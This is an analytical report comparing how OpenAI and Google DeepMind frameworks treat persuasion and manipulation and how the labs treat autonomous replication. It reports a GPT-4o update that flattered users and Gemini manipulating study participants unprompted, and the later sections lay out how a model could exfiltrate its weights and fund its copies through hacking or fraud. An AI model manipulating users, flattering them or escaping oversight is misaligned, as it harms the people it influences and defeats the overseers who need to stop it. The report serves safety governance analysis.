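OpenAI measures how often its models comply with the Model Spec. In February 2025, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it began collecting difficult prompts that test each principle, written partly by models and reviewed by human experts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require a minimum compliance rate for release, so a poor result on political manipulation would give staff a reason to retrain the model but would not oblige them to withhold it.

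OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Two of the five values at the top of the new version, honesty and human agency, bear on persuasion. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had introduced the Spec with three broader aims: to deploy useful models, prevent serious harm, and protect the company from legal and reputational damage.

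This makes the Spec somewhat stricter about persuasion in principle. The 2025 rule dealt with users who want to manipulate other people. A value of human agency also covers the model's own influence on the person it is talking to, including unplanned influence. But much of OpenAI's new guidance on agency consists of defaults, which developers and users can generally adjust, so the practical change may be small. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them "philosophically and practically similar".

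Mowshowitz's main criticism matters more here than his overall verdict. He found that any one of several principles would settle many of the new examples, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in a difficult case. Manipulation consists largely of difficult cases. Everyone agrees that a model should not invent a scandal about a candidate. It is much harder to say whether a model that knows a user is anxious about money may lead with the tax argument when asked which party to vote for, as a human canvasser would without hesitation.

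### Usage policies and investigations

The second channel, the ban on political campaigning and lobbying, applies to customers. In October 2025 OpenAI merged its usage policies into one set for all its products and kept the ban, listing it beside bans on election interference and attempts to discourage people from voting. The company therefore did not loosen the written rule after it dropped the category.

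The ban is broader than the Model Spec's rule in one respect. A campaign that uses ChatGPT to write a generic leaflet breaks the usage policy even if the Spec allows the model to write it. Enforcement therefore depends on OpenAI working out who is asking and why. When OpenAI dropped the category, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would watch for violations after releasing a model. This means a violation can't delay the release of the model involved, though OpenAI can close the customer's account.

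The small group that wants 2.5 million conversations with voters before an election would violate the ban from its first message. To stop it in time, OpenAI would have only a few weeks to connect traffic that might run through many accounts or an innocent-looking app. That much traffic is hard to hide, but a group that used the model only to draft scripts and train its canvassers would leave far fewer traces.

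The third channel is investigations, in which OpenAI looks for networks of accounts used for influence operations, scams or hacking, closes them, and publishes case reports. Between February 2024, when it began public reporting, and October 2025, the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks across all three categories. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a newer report, dated 8 October 2026, on disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations.

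OpenAI's investigators have rated the impact of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. An operation in the lowest category stays within one community on one platform. In higher categories, an operation's content has spread across platforms, reached the mainstream press or been repeated by celebrities. In the highest, it has led to a change in policy or a risk of violence. In OpenAI's first large report of this kind, in May 2024, none of the five operations rated above two.

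The scale measures how far content travelled, which depends on distribution at least as much as on the quality of the writing. An operation with brilliant arguments and no audience would get a rating of one. The case reports also cover only detected operations, and no one knows how many went undetected. The reports are good evidence that OpenAI finds and stops some abuse, but weak evidence that its models are not very persuasive, because the ratings would be about as low if the most skilful operators had escaped notice.

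Both channels also cover only models running on OpenAI's own servers. In August 2025 the company published the weights of two gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run privately. OpenAI cannot monitor those conversations or stop misuse by closing an account. Testing the models for persuasion before release would have given some information about what people could do with them afterwards. Under OpenAI's framework, publishing weights is a reason for new testing, but only in the Tracked Categories.

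### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, ten days after the framework changed, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more flattering. The model praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This was a problem of influence, though unrelated to elections. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The following week, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened the one that had limited flattery. Automated tests before release and a trial with a small group of users had good results, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company released the model.

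The missing persuasion category should not be blamed for this, because the update might well have passed every persuasion test of February 2025. ChangeMyView rewards a model for moving people away from an opinion they hold, whereas flattery reinforces that opinion. The episode does show that a model can influence very many people through ordinary conversation, without a propagandist or a usage policy violation. The second and third channels could not have detected that influence.

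OpenAI responded with a stronger commitment than it had made for any of the three channels. It said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a number. It also began to report a measure of flattery, on which lower scores are better. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, the new default model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI can now block a launch over flattery, but only at its own discretion, because it did not announce a score above which a model is too flattering to release.

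### Tests for emotional reliance

The newer tests of emotional reliance cover another form of influence. OpenAI describes the first as a check that a model does not produce answers forbidden by the company's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. Another language model grades the answers, and the score is the share that break no policy. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), the company decided in October 2025 to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its baseline safety testing.

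OpenAI published the first results in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with the one launched on 3 October. The score on emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976, meaning the share of answers that broke the policy fell from 49% to about 2%. The score on mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926. OpenAI builds these benchmarks from hard cases, so the 49% failure rate does not apply to ordinary use. But the August model had been the default for weeks before OpenAI published a test on which it scored poorly.

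Part of the gain may be narrower than it looks, because OpenAI created the test sets for the same launch as the improved model, and a company that writes a test while fixing the behaviour it measures will usually pass. Evidence that the gain lasts in long conversations, where attachment tends to form, would be more useful. OpenAI has since tested Astra in extended, deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users who adapt to what the model writes, and it checked every reply for policy violations instead of only the last. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm.

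OpenAI trained Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with users it believes to be under 18, and not to present itself to them as a substitute for relationships with real people. Emotional reliance is one of six areas in OpenAI's tests for this age group, and Astra did better than Sol in all six. OpenAI's rule for users of every age is that a model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships.

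OpenAI runs the baseline tests without the extra filters that protect its public products, and says it wants the model's underlying behaviour to meet its "safety bar". The Preparedness Framework contains no such bar for emotional reliance. A bad result could delay a launch if the people in charge thought it serious enough, as with flattery, but an outsider can't check whether a given score should have delayed one.

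### How much of the old category remains

These tests are better than the earlier ones in one way. A simulated conversation with many turns is much closer than a single forum reply to the repeated exposure and emotional reliance that OpenAI had seen in real influence operations. The new tests also address harm to the user, which Courtney Radsch had accused the company of neglecting.

The tests described here do not measure how persuasive a model is, which the Beta was written to track. Suppose that OpenAI's next model could shift voters' opinions twice as far as a skilled human campaigner. It would still do well on all of these tests if it refused every request for targeted political manipulation, avoided flattery, discouraged emotional dependence and reported its own work honestly. Nothing in the published process would require OpenAI to find out how persuasive the model was, whereas under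 the Beta staff would have had to grade that ability before release.

Good behavior reduces the danger from a model with a dangerous ability, perhaps by a great deal. But that behavior depends on safeguards, and OpenAI decides how strong they need to be partly by estimating how dangerous the ability is. It still makes this estimate first for biology, while for political persuasion it has kept the refusals and monitoring and stopped publishing the estimate.

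OpenAI has not dropped the subject entirely. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document it published in 2026, lists harmful manipulation among the key risk categories the company assesses, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN and loss of control.

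## Google DeepMind's addition of harmful manipulation in September 2025

On 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which added a harmful manipulation category. Neither of the two earlier versions had a category for influence over people. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the addition as a way to put the company's own research on manipulation into practice. Google published nothing comparable to OpenAI's five criteria for including a category. It says it tracks domains where early research suggests severe risks are most likely to arise.

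Axios noted the contrast with OpenAI in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* and asked Google what it was doing about the danger. A Google representative said the company was tracking the capability and had developed new tests, including studies with human participants.

### The definition, part by part

The category has one Critical Capability Level (CCL). A model reaches it when its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" among the people who interact with it. The changes must occur in settings Google has identified as high-stakes, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale" as a result. Google has not set a numerical threshold for any part of this definition.

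"Systematically" seems to exclude a model that persuades only the occasional person. The effect must presumably recur across many people, so that someone could reliably exploit it. "Substantially" excludes small shifts, though Google does not say whether five points on a hundred-point opinion scale would be small. The model must also change behaviour, not just belief. A chatbot that made people more favourable to a policy would not qualify if none of them voted, paid or signed any differently.

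The framework does not name the high-stakes contexts. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), staff concentrated on domains where the company's experts thought severe harm was most likely. The company's published studies have covered public policy, finance and health. The CCL's reference to interactions limits it to people who talk with the model. Google's category therefore appears to exclude a group that uses a model only to write leaflets, whereas OpenAI's Beta framework would have covered such a group because it also counted static content such as articles.

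Harm counts as "additional" if it goes beyond what would happen without generative AI, which resembles OpenAI's novelty criterion. Unlike OpenAI, Google sets no numerical bar for severe harm, but it considers more kinds of harm. Its threat modelling includes economic, physical and psychological harm, as well as harm to society such as the degradation of democracy. A manipulated election could therefore count as severe in itself, whereas under OpenAI's definition it would count only because of any resulting deaths or losses.

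Google classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside weapons and hacking. In its threat model, a person uses a released or stolen model to manipulate others. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have fallen outside the category because nobody intended to misuse it. Google's misalignment thresholds would not have covered it either, since they concern a model's ability to evade oversight and undermine human control. A model that led its users into bad decisions without anyone intending it could pass both sets of tests.

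### Manipulation and rational persuasion

Google built on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues. The paper treats persuasion as any attempt to change what someone believes or does, and manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) illustrates the difference with one model that gives a patient facts to help them make a good medical decision, and another that uses fear to push the patient into a harmful one.

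OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Beta) graded a good op-ed and a successful con on the same scale. Google's distinction between persuasion and harmful manipulation separates them, at least in principle, and addresses the objection that changing someone's mind often benefits them.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and it occurs even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm is the damage that results when the attempt succeeds, such as lost savings. Because the Frontier Safety Framework deals with capabilities and severe consequences, Google assesses only outcome harm under the CCL. The EU Code of Practice uses the same category and also defines it mainly by outcomes.

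A model reaches the CCL based on the size of its results, even though influence is manipulative because of its method. If a model swayed millions of voters with accurate but carefully selected facts, Google would have to decide whether that ability was "manipulative". The framework's glossary does not settle this, because it describes the category as the risk from models with high manipulative capabilities.

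### How Gemini 3 Pro scored

Google released the first detailed results in November 2025, with its Gemini 3 Pro model. Staff ran two kinds of test. An efficacy test measures whether people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking with the model. A propensity test counts how often the model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Google relies mainly on efficacy for the CCL, because someone who misuses a model cares whether the manipulation works.

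For the efficacy test, the company recruited 610 people in Britain through an online platform. Some talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a set position and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. Staff recorded each person's opinion as a number before and after, then asked whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

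On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both influenced people significantly more than the flashcards did. The test found no significant difference between the two models. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL and that its results "did not near alert thresholds". In cybersecurity, the same model had crossed the alert threshold but stayed below the CCL.

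The finding that the new model was no better than the old one deserves some caution. If each model were tested on about 200 participants and roughly half of them changed their minds, a gap of less than about ten percentage points would usually not be statistically significant. A series of such tests could miss several modest improvements in a row, although a comparison with the fixed alert threshold would eventually reveal the total improvement. Google has not published the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close the new model is to it.

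In the propensity tests, however, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when it was instructed to persuade and when it only had to help a simulated user reach a decision. Google saw no sign that the increase made the model more effective, and said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and explore further safeguards.

Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on topics such as radicalization and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. This is evidence about the model's safeguards, but it shows little about how persuasive the model would be if someone bypassed them.

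Google's assessment of the category has since grown. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has eleven pages on the manipulation CCL, compared with about five on the CBRN weapons CCL and two on the cyber CCL. Its chapter on misuse safeguards has sections on cybersecurity and CBRN but none on manipulation.

### The study of 10,101 people

In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published a much larger study of Gemini 3 Pro, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). It reports nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries, with 3,590 participants in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

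The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three conditions. In the first, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and was told to use specific manipulative tactics. In the second, it had the same kind of goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. In the third, the control, people used no AI and turned over cards whose arguments favoured one side. Conversations with the model lasted at least five exchanges.

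Participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after. Views that started neutral or on the model's side counted as strengthened if they moved at least half the remaining distance toward the end of the scale. Views that started on the other side counted as flipped if they crossed the midpoint.

The researchers then measured behaviour in two ways. The first was whether participants made a commitment in principle, by signing a petition in the policy experiments or asking to see an adviser in the other two subjects. The second was whether they committed what they believed was real money. They could donate part of a bonus of about three dollars to a campaign group, stake an extra dollar on the investment strategy they had just chosen, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told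 participants this afterwards.

The table gives the results as odds ratios against the cards. A ratio of 1 means that the model did no better than the cards. In finance, for example, some participants initially favoured one fund and were given arguments against it, either on cards or by the model. Among these participants, 35% of those who read cards later put most of their imaginary capital in the other fund, compared with 65% of those who talked with the model told to manipulate, which gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A dagger marks results that differed significantly from the cards.

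| Outcome | Model's instructions | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Goal and tactics | 1.46† | 4.76† | 1.04 |
| Belief strengthened | Goal only | 1.39† | 3.53† | 0.73† |
| Belief flipped | Goal and tactics | 2.10† | 3.44† | 1.42† |
| Belief flipped | Goal only | 1.83† | 3.05† | 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | Goal and tactics | 1.34† | 1.20 | 1.07 |
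| Commitment in principle | Goal only | 1.25† | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | Goal and tactics | 1.25 | 1.52† | 1.16 |
| Commitment of money | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.38† | 1.02 |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where people who talked with the model given only a goal were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about medical subjects made it dull, and participants rated it as repetitive and less knowledgeable on health topics. The cards were also unusually persuasive in health, perhaps because they were presented as reviews by other users.

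In policy and finance, the model changed people's behaviour less than their beliefs. About 40% of people who talked with the manipulative model about public policy agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards. For donations the figures were 15% and 12%, a difference that could be due to chance. The CCL covers both belief and behaviour, so testing opinions alone would have made the model seem closer to reaching that level.

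Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to make commitments on health and public policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A company that tested only in Britain, as Google did for the November report, could misjudge the risk elsewhere.

It is unclear how close these results come to the CCL. The shift in finance was arguably substantial, and it appeared with both sets of instructions. But the participants were dividing an imaginary $1,000 between funds they had never heard of, and had little reason to stick with their first choice. A detailed conversation may also simply have taught them more about the funds than a few cards could. The experiments could not show severe harm, because ethical rules prevent researchers from causing it. King cautions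 that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

Another problem is that the comparison with cards may overstate the harm a model adds. Google wants to measure that harm against a world without generative AI, but that world contains telephone scammers and campaign volunteers as well as printed arguments. Part of the model's advantage over the cards may exist because conversation is more persuasive than reading. Including a third group that talked with a skilled human would have provided a more direct measure of the added danger.

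### Why efficacy and propensity differ

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to search the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an outside group
- casting doubt on institutions or on the people around the user
- making users doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one of these appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. The model therefore sometimes manipulated people without being told to.

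Telling the model to manipulate made much less difference to the results. In public policy, the two versions of the model did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Across all three subjects, the version told to manipulate did significantly better on only three of twelve comparisons, two of them in health.

Particular tactics had mixed associations with success. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to show less change, while those that maligned outsiders or cast doubt on institutions tended to show more. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. The direction of causation is also unclear, because a model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting it.

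The counts depend on a judge that agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but matched human labels on only 57% of a set of difficult cases. Manipulation often lies in tone and emphasis, so difficult cases are probably common in real conversations.

A company therefore can't substitute one measure for the other. If it trained a model to avoid all eight tactics, the propensity score would improve, but the model might remain as persuasive as before. Someone misusing the model would not need an openly malicious prompt, since an ordinary-looking instruction to argue for one side worked nearly as well in public policy and finance. This makes misuse harder to spot from a customer's instructions.

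Google's efficacy score counts every change of mind, including those that honest arguments produced, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive efficacy". In practice, the main test for the harmful manipulation CCL measures persuasion in general. It is much like the test OpenAI used for GPT-4o in 2024, with measures of behaviour added.

### Independent experiments

Researchers outside Google have found persuasive effects too, and Akbulut and colleagues review the main experiments. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in Science, found that models' persuasiveness depended most on the amount of factual information in their answers. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual made less difference. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025),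 by Lin and colleagues in Nature, found that models effectively persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, again by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

Other experiments compared models with people. The 2026 version of the study that first appeared in May 2025 again found that models can be more persuasive than people with a financial incentive to persuade. Models have also outperformed political consultants. These comparisons are stronger than those in Google's cards because they address whether a model adds anything to what a motivated human could already do.

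Evidence on tailoring is less settled. A 2024 study by Matz and colleagues found that messages written to fit a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones, while Hackenburg's team found only small effects. If persuasion comes mostly from facts and tailoring adds little, the rule against targeted political manipulation in OpenAI's Model Spec restricts the less important means of persuasion.

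This also matters for Google's category, because El-Sayed and colleagues describe rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts and treat it as the more benign kind of persuasion. The CCL's wording may therefore leave out most of the ability that these experiments measured. However, the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is blurred, because a persuader can mislead people with true statements by omitting everything that supports the other side. Every condition in Google's own experiments gave people a one-sided picture.

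None of these experiments shows harm at severe scale. According to Akbulut and colleagues, earlier work of this kind measured changes in belief but not behaviour, so it could not show that a model had met even the first half of Google's definition. Severe harm would also require lasting effects that reach very many people and leave them or their society much worse off.

Google's policy experiments make the election campaign imagined earlier more plausible, but they do not show that it would work. The small group running that campaign needed to convert one voter in fifty over 2.5 million conversations. In the experiments, 46% of the people who began on the other side crossed the midpoint after talking with the model that had only a goal, compared with 31% of those who read cards. That difference of 15 percentage points is far larger than the 2% the group needed. But the researchers counted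 someone who moved from 48 to 52 on a policy question as a convert, and they measured the change immediately. Party loyalties are harder to shift, and the participants had agreed to take part and were paid. The group would still have to find millions of willing listeners, and the effect would have to last until polling day.

Researchers have also tested whether models will attempt harmful persuasion when asked. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion on controversial and conspiratorial subjects almost every time, but less often on plainly harmful ones. In the follow-up, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved and Google's had got worse. These results measure propensity, so they are not evidence that Gemini has approached the CCL.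 They do suggest that Gemini would be less likely than its rivals to refuse a malicious user.

### The category in version 3.1

Google kept harmful manipulation when it revised the framework in April 2026 and left the wording of the CCL unchanged. Google still labels the CCL "exploratory" and describes research into severe risk from manipulation as at an early stage, so the category may change substantially.

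Google's "exploratory" label on the manipulation CCL means that the company is unsure where the threshold should be. Crossing the threshold still triggers the same duties as for biological weapons. Unlike the misalignment levels in version 3.0, which Google also called exploratory, the manipulation CCL has always had a rule for accepting or refusing a model, because it belongs to the misuse domains.

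The main change was to security. Version 3.0 recommended Security Level 2 on the research organization RAND's scale for protecting model weights. Version 3.1 raised this to Level 2+, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google's examples include background checks, insider-threat teams, and round-the-clock incident response. Google made the same change for CBRN and cyber, so the increase does not reflect new concern about manipulation in particular.

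Google did not set a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), its new lower threshold, for manipulation or cyber, though it says it may add more TCLs as its threat modelling develops. Without a TCL for manipulation, the framework requires nothing specific until a model nears the Critical Capability Level (CCL). Suppose a model could reliably talk lonely people out of their savings, and criminals used it to steal a few hundred million dollars a year. That harm might well be significant without being severe. A TCL would require Google to assess the remaining risk and decide whether it was acceptable before releasing the model.

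### Slow harm as a reason to drop or to keep a category

Google recommends no more than Level 2+ because it expects the harm to build up at "lower velocity" than in other scenarios and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It therefore judges that security measures that greatly hinder innovation would be disproportionate.

These reasons closely match OpenAI's fifth criterion, that severe harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. Harm that builds up slowly is not instantaneous, and harm that society can defend against has a remedy. OpenAI did not say which of its criteria persuasion had failed, though an election campaign fits this one least well. The two companies may largely agree about how manipulation does harm, but they draw different conclusions. OpenAI excludes this kind of risk from its Tracked Categories, while Google includes it in its framework and then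 considers how quickly the harm builds up and whether society can defend against it when deciding how heavily to protect a model's weights.

Google's approach makes more sense for a slow risk. People can use the extra time to respond only if they know the harm is happening, and regular tests are one way to find out. Journalists, courts and electoral authorities would prepare differently if they knew that a new model changed twice as many minds as the last one. Google's published results allow at least a rough comparison between its models, while OpenAI has published no persuasion grade since GPT-4.5.

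The argument about social defences is weaker for stolen weights than for a model on Google's servers. Google can monitor its own service and close accounts, but a thief could run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Only platforms and institutions outside Google could then counter the manipulation, and some of them might be its targets. But the argument has little practical effect at present, because Google recommends the same Level 2+ for CBRN weapons, where it regards defence as difficult.

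OpenAI's approach also has the advantage of keeping the list short and avoiding tests against a threshold that nobody can yet locate. Google has run experiments with more than ten thousand people, and the results still can't show how near a model is to causing severe harm. A finding that the CCL was "not reached" may sound more reassuring than the evidence allows, since the public doesn't know the alert threshold or what Google would count as severe. Google's tests might well fail OpenAI's second criterion, which requires measurements that closely track severe harm.

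That objection carries less weight because a developer can test for a risk without setting a precise threshold. Google's work on manipulation would fit well in OpenAI's Research Categories tier. Google's framework had no such tier, so Google placed an immature category among its misuse risks and marked it "exploratory".

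## Autonomous replication at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all included autonomous replication in their first frameworks, but none has a capability threshold for it today. OpenAI removed persuasion in a single step, but the three companies moved away from replication more gradually, as each turned to a related ability that it thought more urgent or found easier to define.

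Autonomous replication means that a model copies itself, obtains resources and keeps running without human help. The model first needs its own weights, which it can copy from the developer's computers ("self-exfiltration") or obtain after someone steals or publishes them. It must then find computers powerful enough to run them, earn or steal the money to pay for those computers, and start new copies faster than people shut down the old ones. If it succeeds, the developer can no longer retrain, monitor or switch off the copies. Anthropic warned in September 2023 that models able to spread like this might act against their designers' intentions and so cause a catastrophe "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them".

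### How the first frameworks listed it

Anthropic's first policy named only two general sources of catastrophic risk, misuse and "autonomy and replication". It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards, and replication appeared at two of the levels.

The lower level, ASL-3, covered replication "in the lab". A model reached it by succeeding at half of a set of tasks that tested basic skills for gathering resources and surviving in the real world. Anthropic developed these tasks with advice from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a testing organization now called METR. Nobody tried to stop the model during the tasks, which made them much easier than real survival. Anthropic therefore thought an ASL-3 model was unlikely to survive long outside the lab, or to steal its own weights if even simple security measures were in place. It still wanted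 strong security, partly because someone might steal such a model and later improvements might enable it to spread. If a model reached ASL-3 before the security was ready, Anthropic would pause training.

The definition of the higher level, ASL-4, was only an early guess. It would include models that could replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, though a focused human effort could still stop them. With ARC's help, Anthropic had tested a model similar to Claude 2 and found it below even ASL-3.

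OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) placed replication under model autonomy, together with AI research:

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when told to |
| Medium | Carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for instance by starting a rented server or finishing a paid freelance job; or complete well-specified coding tasks |
| High | Do open-ended machine learning work on a real company codebase that is a significant step toward self-improvement |
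| Critical | Survive and replicate profitably "in the wild" with minimal instruction; or copy itself out past current security; or do AI research with no human help |

A Critical grade after safeguards would in principle have halted a model's development. But the High level concerns only machine learning work, while Medium mentions acquiring resources and Critical mentions replication. A model could therefore get steadily better at surviving on its own without any change in its grade until it reached Critical. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomed the document but thought the High threshold for autonomy and the Critical thresholds were too high.

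The grades were also hard to interpret. In January 2025, o3-mini became the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for autonomy because of its better coding and research engineering, but nobody could tell from that grade whether it was any closer to being able to replicate itself.

Google DeepMind made autonomy a separate domain in May 2024, with a single Critical Capability Level (CCL) for models that could pay for and run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. Google's concern differed from Anthropic's. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explained that the main question for autonomy was how far "threat actors" could use such a model to do severe harm. The concern was a criminal using a model that funds its own copies, rather than a model escaping on its own. Google had not yet decided which safeguards the level required. If a model came close to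 the level before suitable safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take further steps such as more precise testing.

### OpenAI's split of model autonomy

In version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI divided model autonomy into three categories. AI Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while Long-range Autonomy and "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" became Research Categories.

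OpenAI gave two reasons for separating self-improvement from the rest. Self-improvement poses a distinct risk, because AI capabilities might accelerate faster than anyone can follow, and OpenAI measures it with different tests. OpenAI wrote that the threat models for the two categories it demoted were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories receive, though those categories might qualify later.

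Separating the abilities made sense because a model can be an excellent research engineer and have no means of paying for a server. A single grade for both was bound to mislead. The demotion is harder to assess, because maturity is not one of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk. Replication fits at least two of them well. It is new because, although computer worms have copied themselves since the 1980s, no worm in 2021 could earn money or switch to a new plan when its first one failed. It may also be irremediable, more clearly so than a manipulated election. OpenAI had written in the Beta that a model able to replicate and survive would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down.

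The case for tracking autonomous replication is weakest on severity, because a threat model has to end in severe harm and a model spreading is only the first step toward it. This is probably what OpenAI meant by an immature threat model. As with persuasion, the same objection applies to self-improvement, which OpenAI tracks.

Under the Beta, further development would have stopped if a model had the ability to replicate. Version 2 lists only one potential response, converting the category into a Tracked Category, and sets no test result or level of ability that would prompt the conversion. Version 2 also dropped the Beta's separate trigger for self-exfiltration. OpenAI now addresses self-exfiltration mainly under cybersecurity, where it notes that a model able to get around sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk.

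### A model that pays for its copies by hacking

OpenAI defines the demoted category narrowly. The model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire the resources to keep growing, and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm, whether or not instructed to. It must do all this "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories".

The last condition prevents double counting. If a self-copying model shut down a power grid, OpenAI would already deal with the attack under cybersecurity and would gain little by assessing it twice. But the condition also excludes many of the most likely cases. A model that breaks into companies, steals money and uses it to rent servers falls outside the replication category, however many copies it makes, because hacking is a tracked capability. How OpenAI treats it then depends on how good it is at hacking. The table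 compares this model with others that pay for their copies in other ways.

| How the model pays for its copies | Where it falls in OpenAI's framework | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into well-defended companies on its own | Cybersecurity, at High or Critical | Apply strong safeguards before release; at Critical, also halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Takes over neglected servers with weak passwords | Cybersecurity, below High | Nothing specific |
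| Defrauds people in conversation | Replication, if the total harm is severe | Study the risk |
| Earns money from legal freelance work | Neither | Nothing specific |

In the first case, the condition does no harm. At the High threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires the same kinds of protection as in biology, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. These requirements are stronger than any attached to the replication category, and they already apply to GPT-6 Astra because it is graded Critical.

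The second case suggests a gap between the replication and cybersecurity categories. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can automate either attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model that tries default passwords on forgotten machines may do neither. On a literal reading, its hacking excludes it from the replication category but is too weak to trigger the cybersecurity rules. The model would still face no required safeguards if OpenAI counted a capability as "tracked" only once it passed a threshold, because it would then fall into the replication category, which requires none. The gap may be small in practice, since a model capable enough to survive indefinitely would probably also be a good hacker.

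Fraud is the main kind of crime left in the replication category, and only because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion on the same day. If persuasion had remained a Tracked Category, a model that supported itself through fraud would also have fallen outside the replication category.

Fraud by a model would have to be enormous to cause severe harm by OpenAI's definition. If each running copy stole $1,000 a day, the model would need about 550,000 copies to take $200 billion in a year. If one server with eight AI chips could run fifty copies at once, that would require 11,000 servers and 88,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the chips would cost about $4 million a day, while the fraud would bring in $550 million, so money would not limit the operation's growth. It would be more likely to fail because cloud companies detected it, banks froze its accounts, or it ran out of people to deceive. These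 obstacles make severe harm through fraud alone seem fairly unlikely, but they depend on institutions that OpenAI does not control.

Under this condition, nearly every escape would begin with an excluded capability, because a model would usually have to hack through OpenAI's security to copy itself out of the company's computers. The replication category therefore applies most naturally to a model that doesn't need to escape, either because OpenAI has published its weights or a user has deliberately set it running.

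### Google DeepMind's move from copies to stealth

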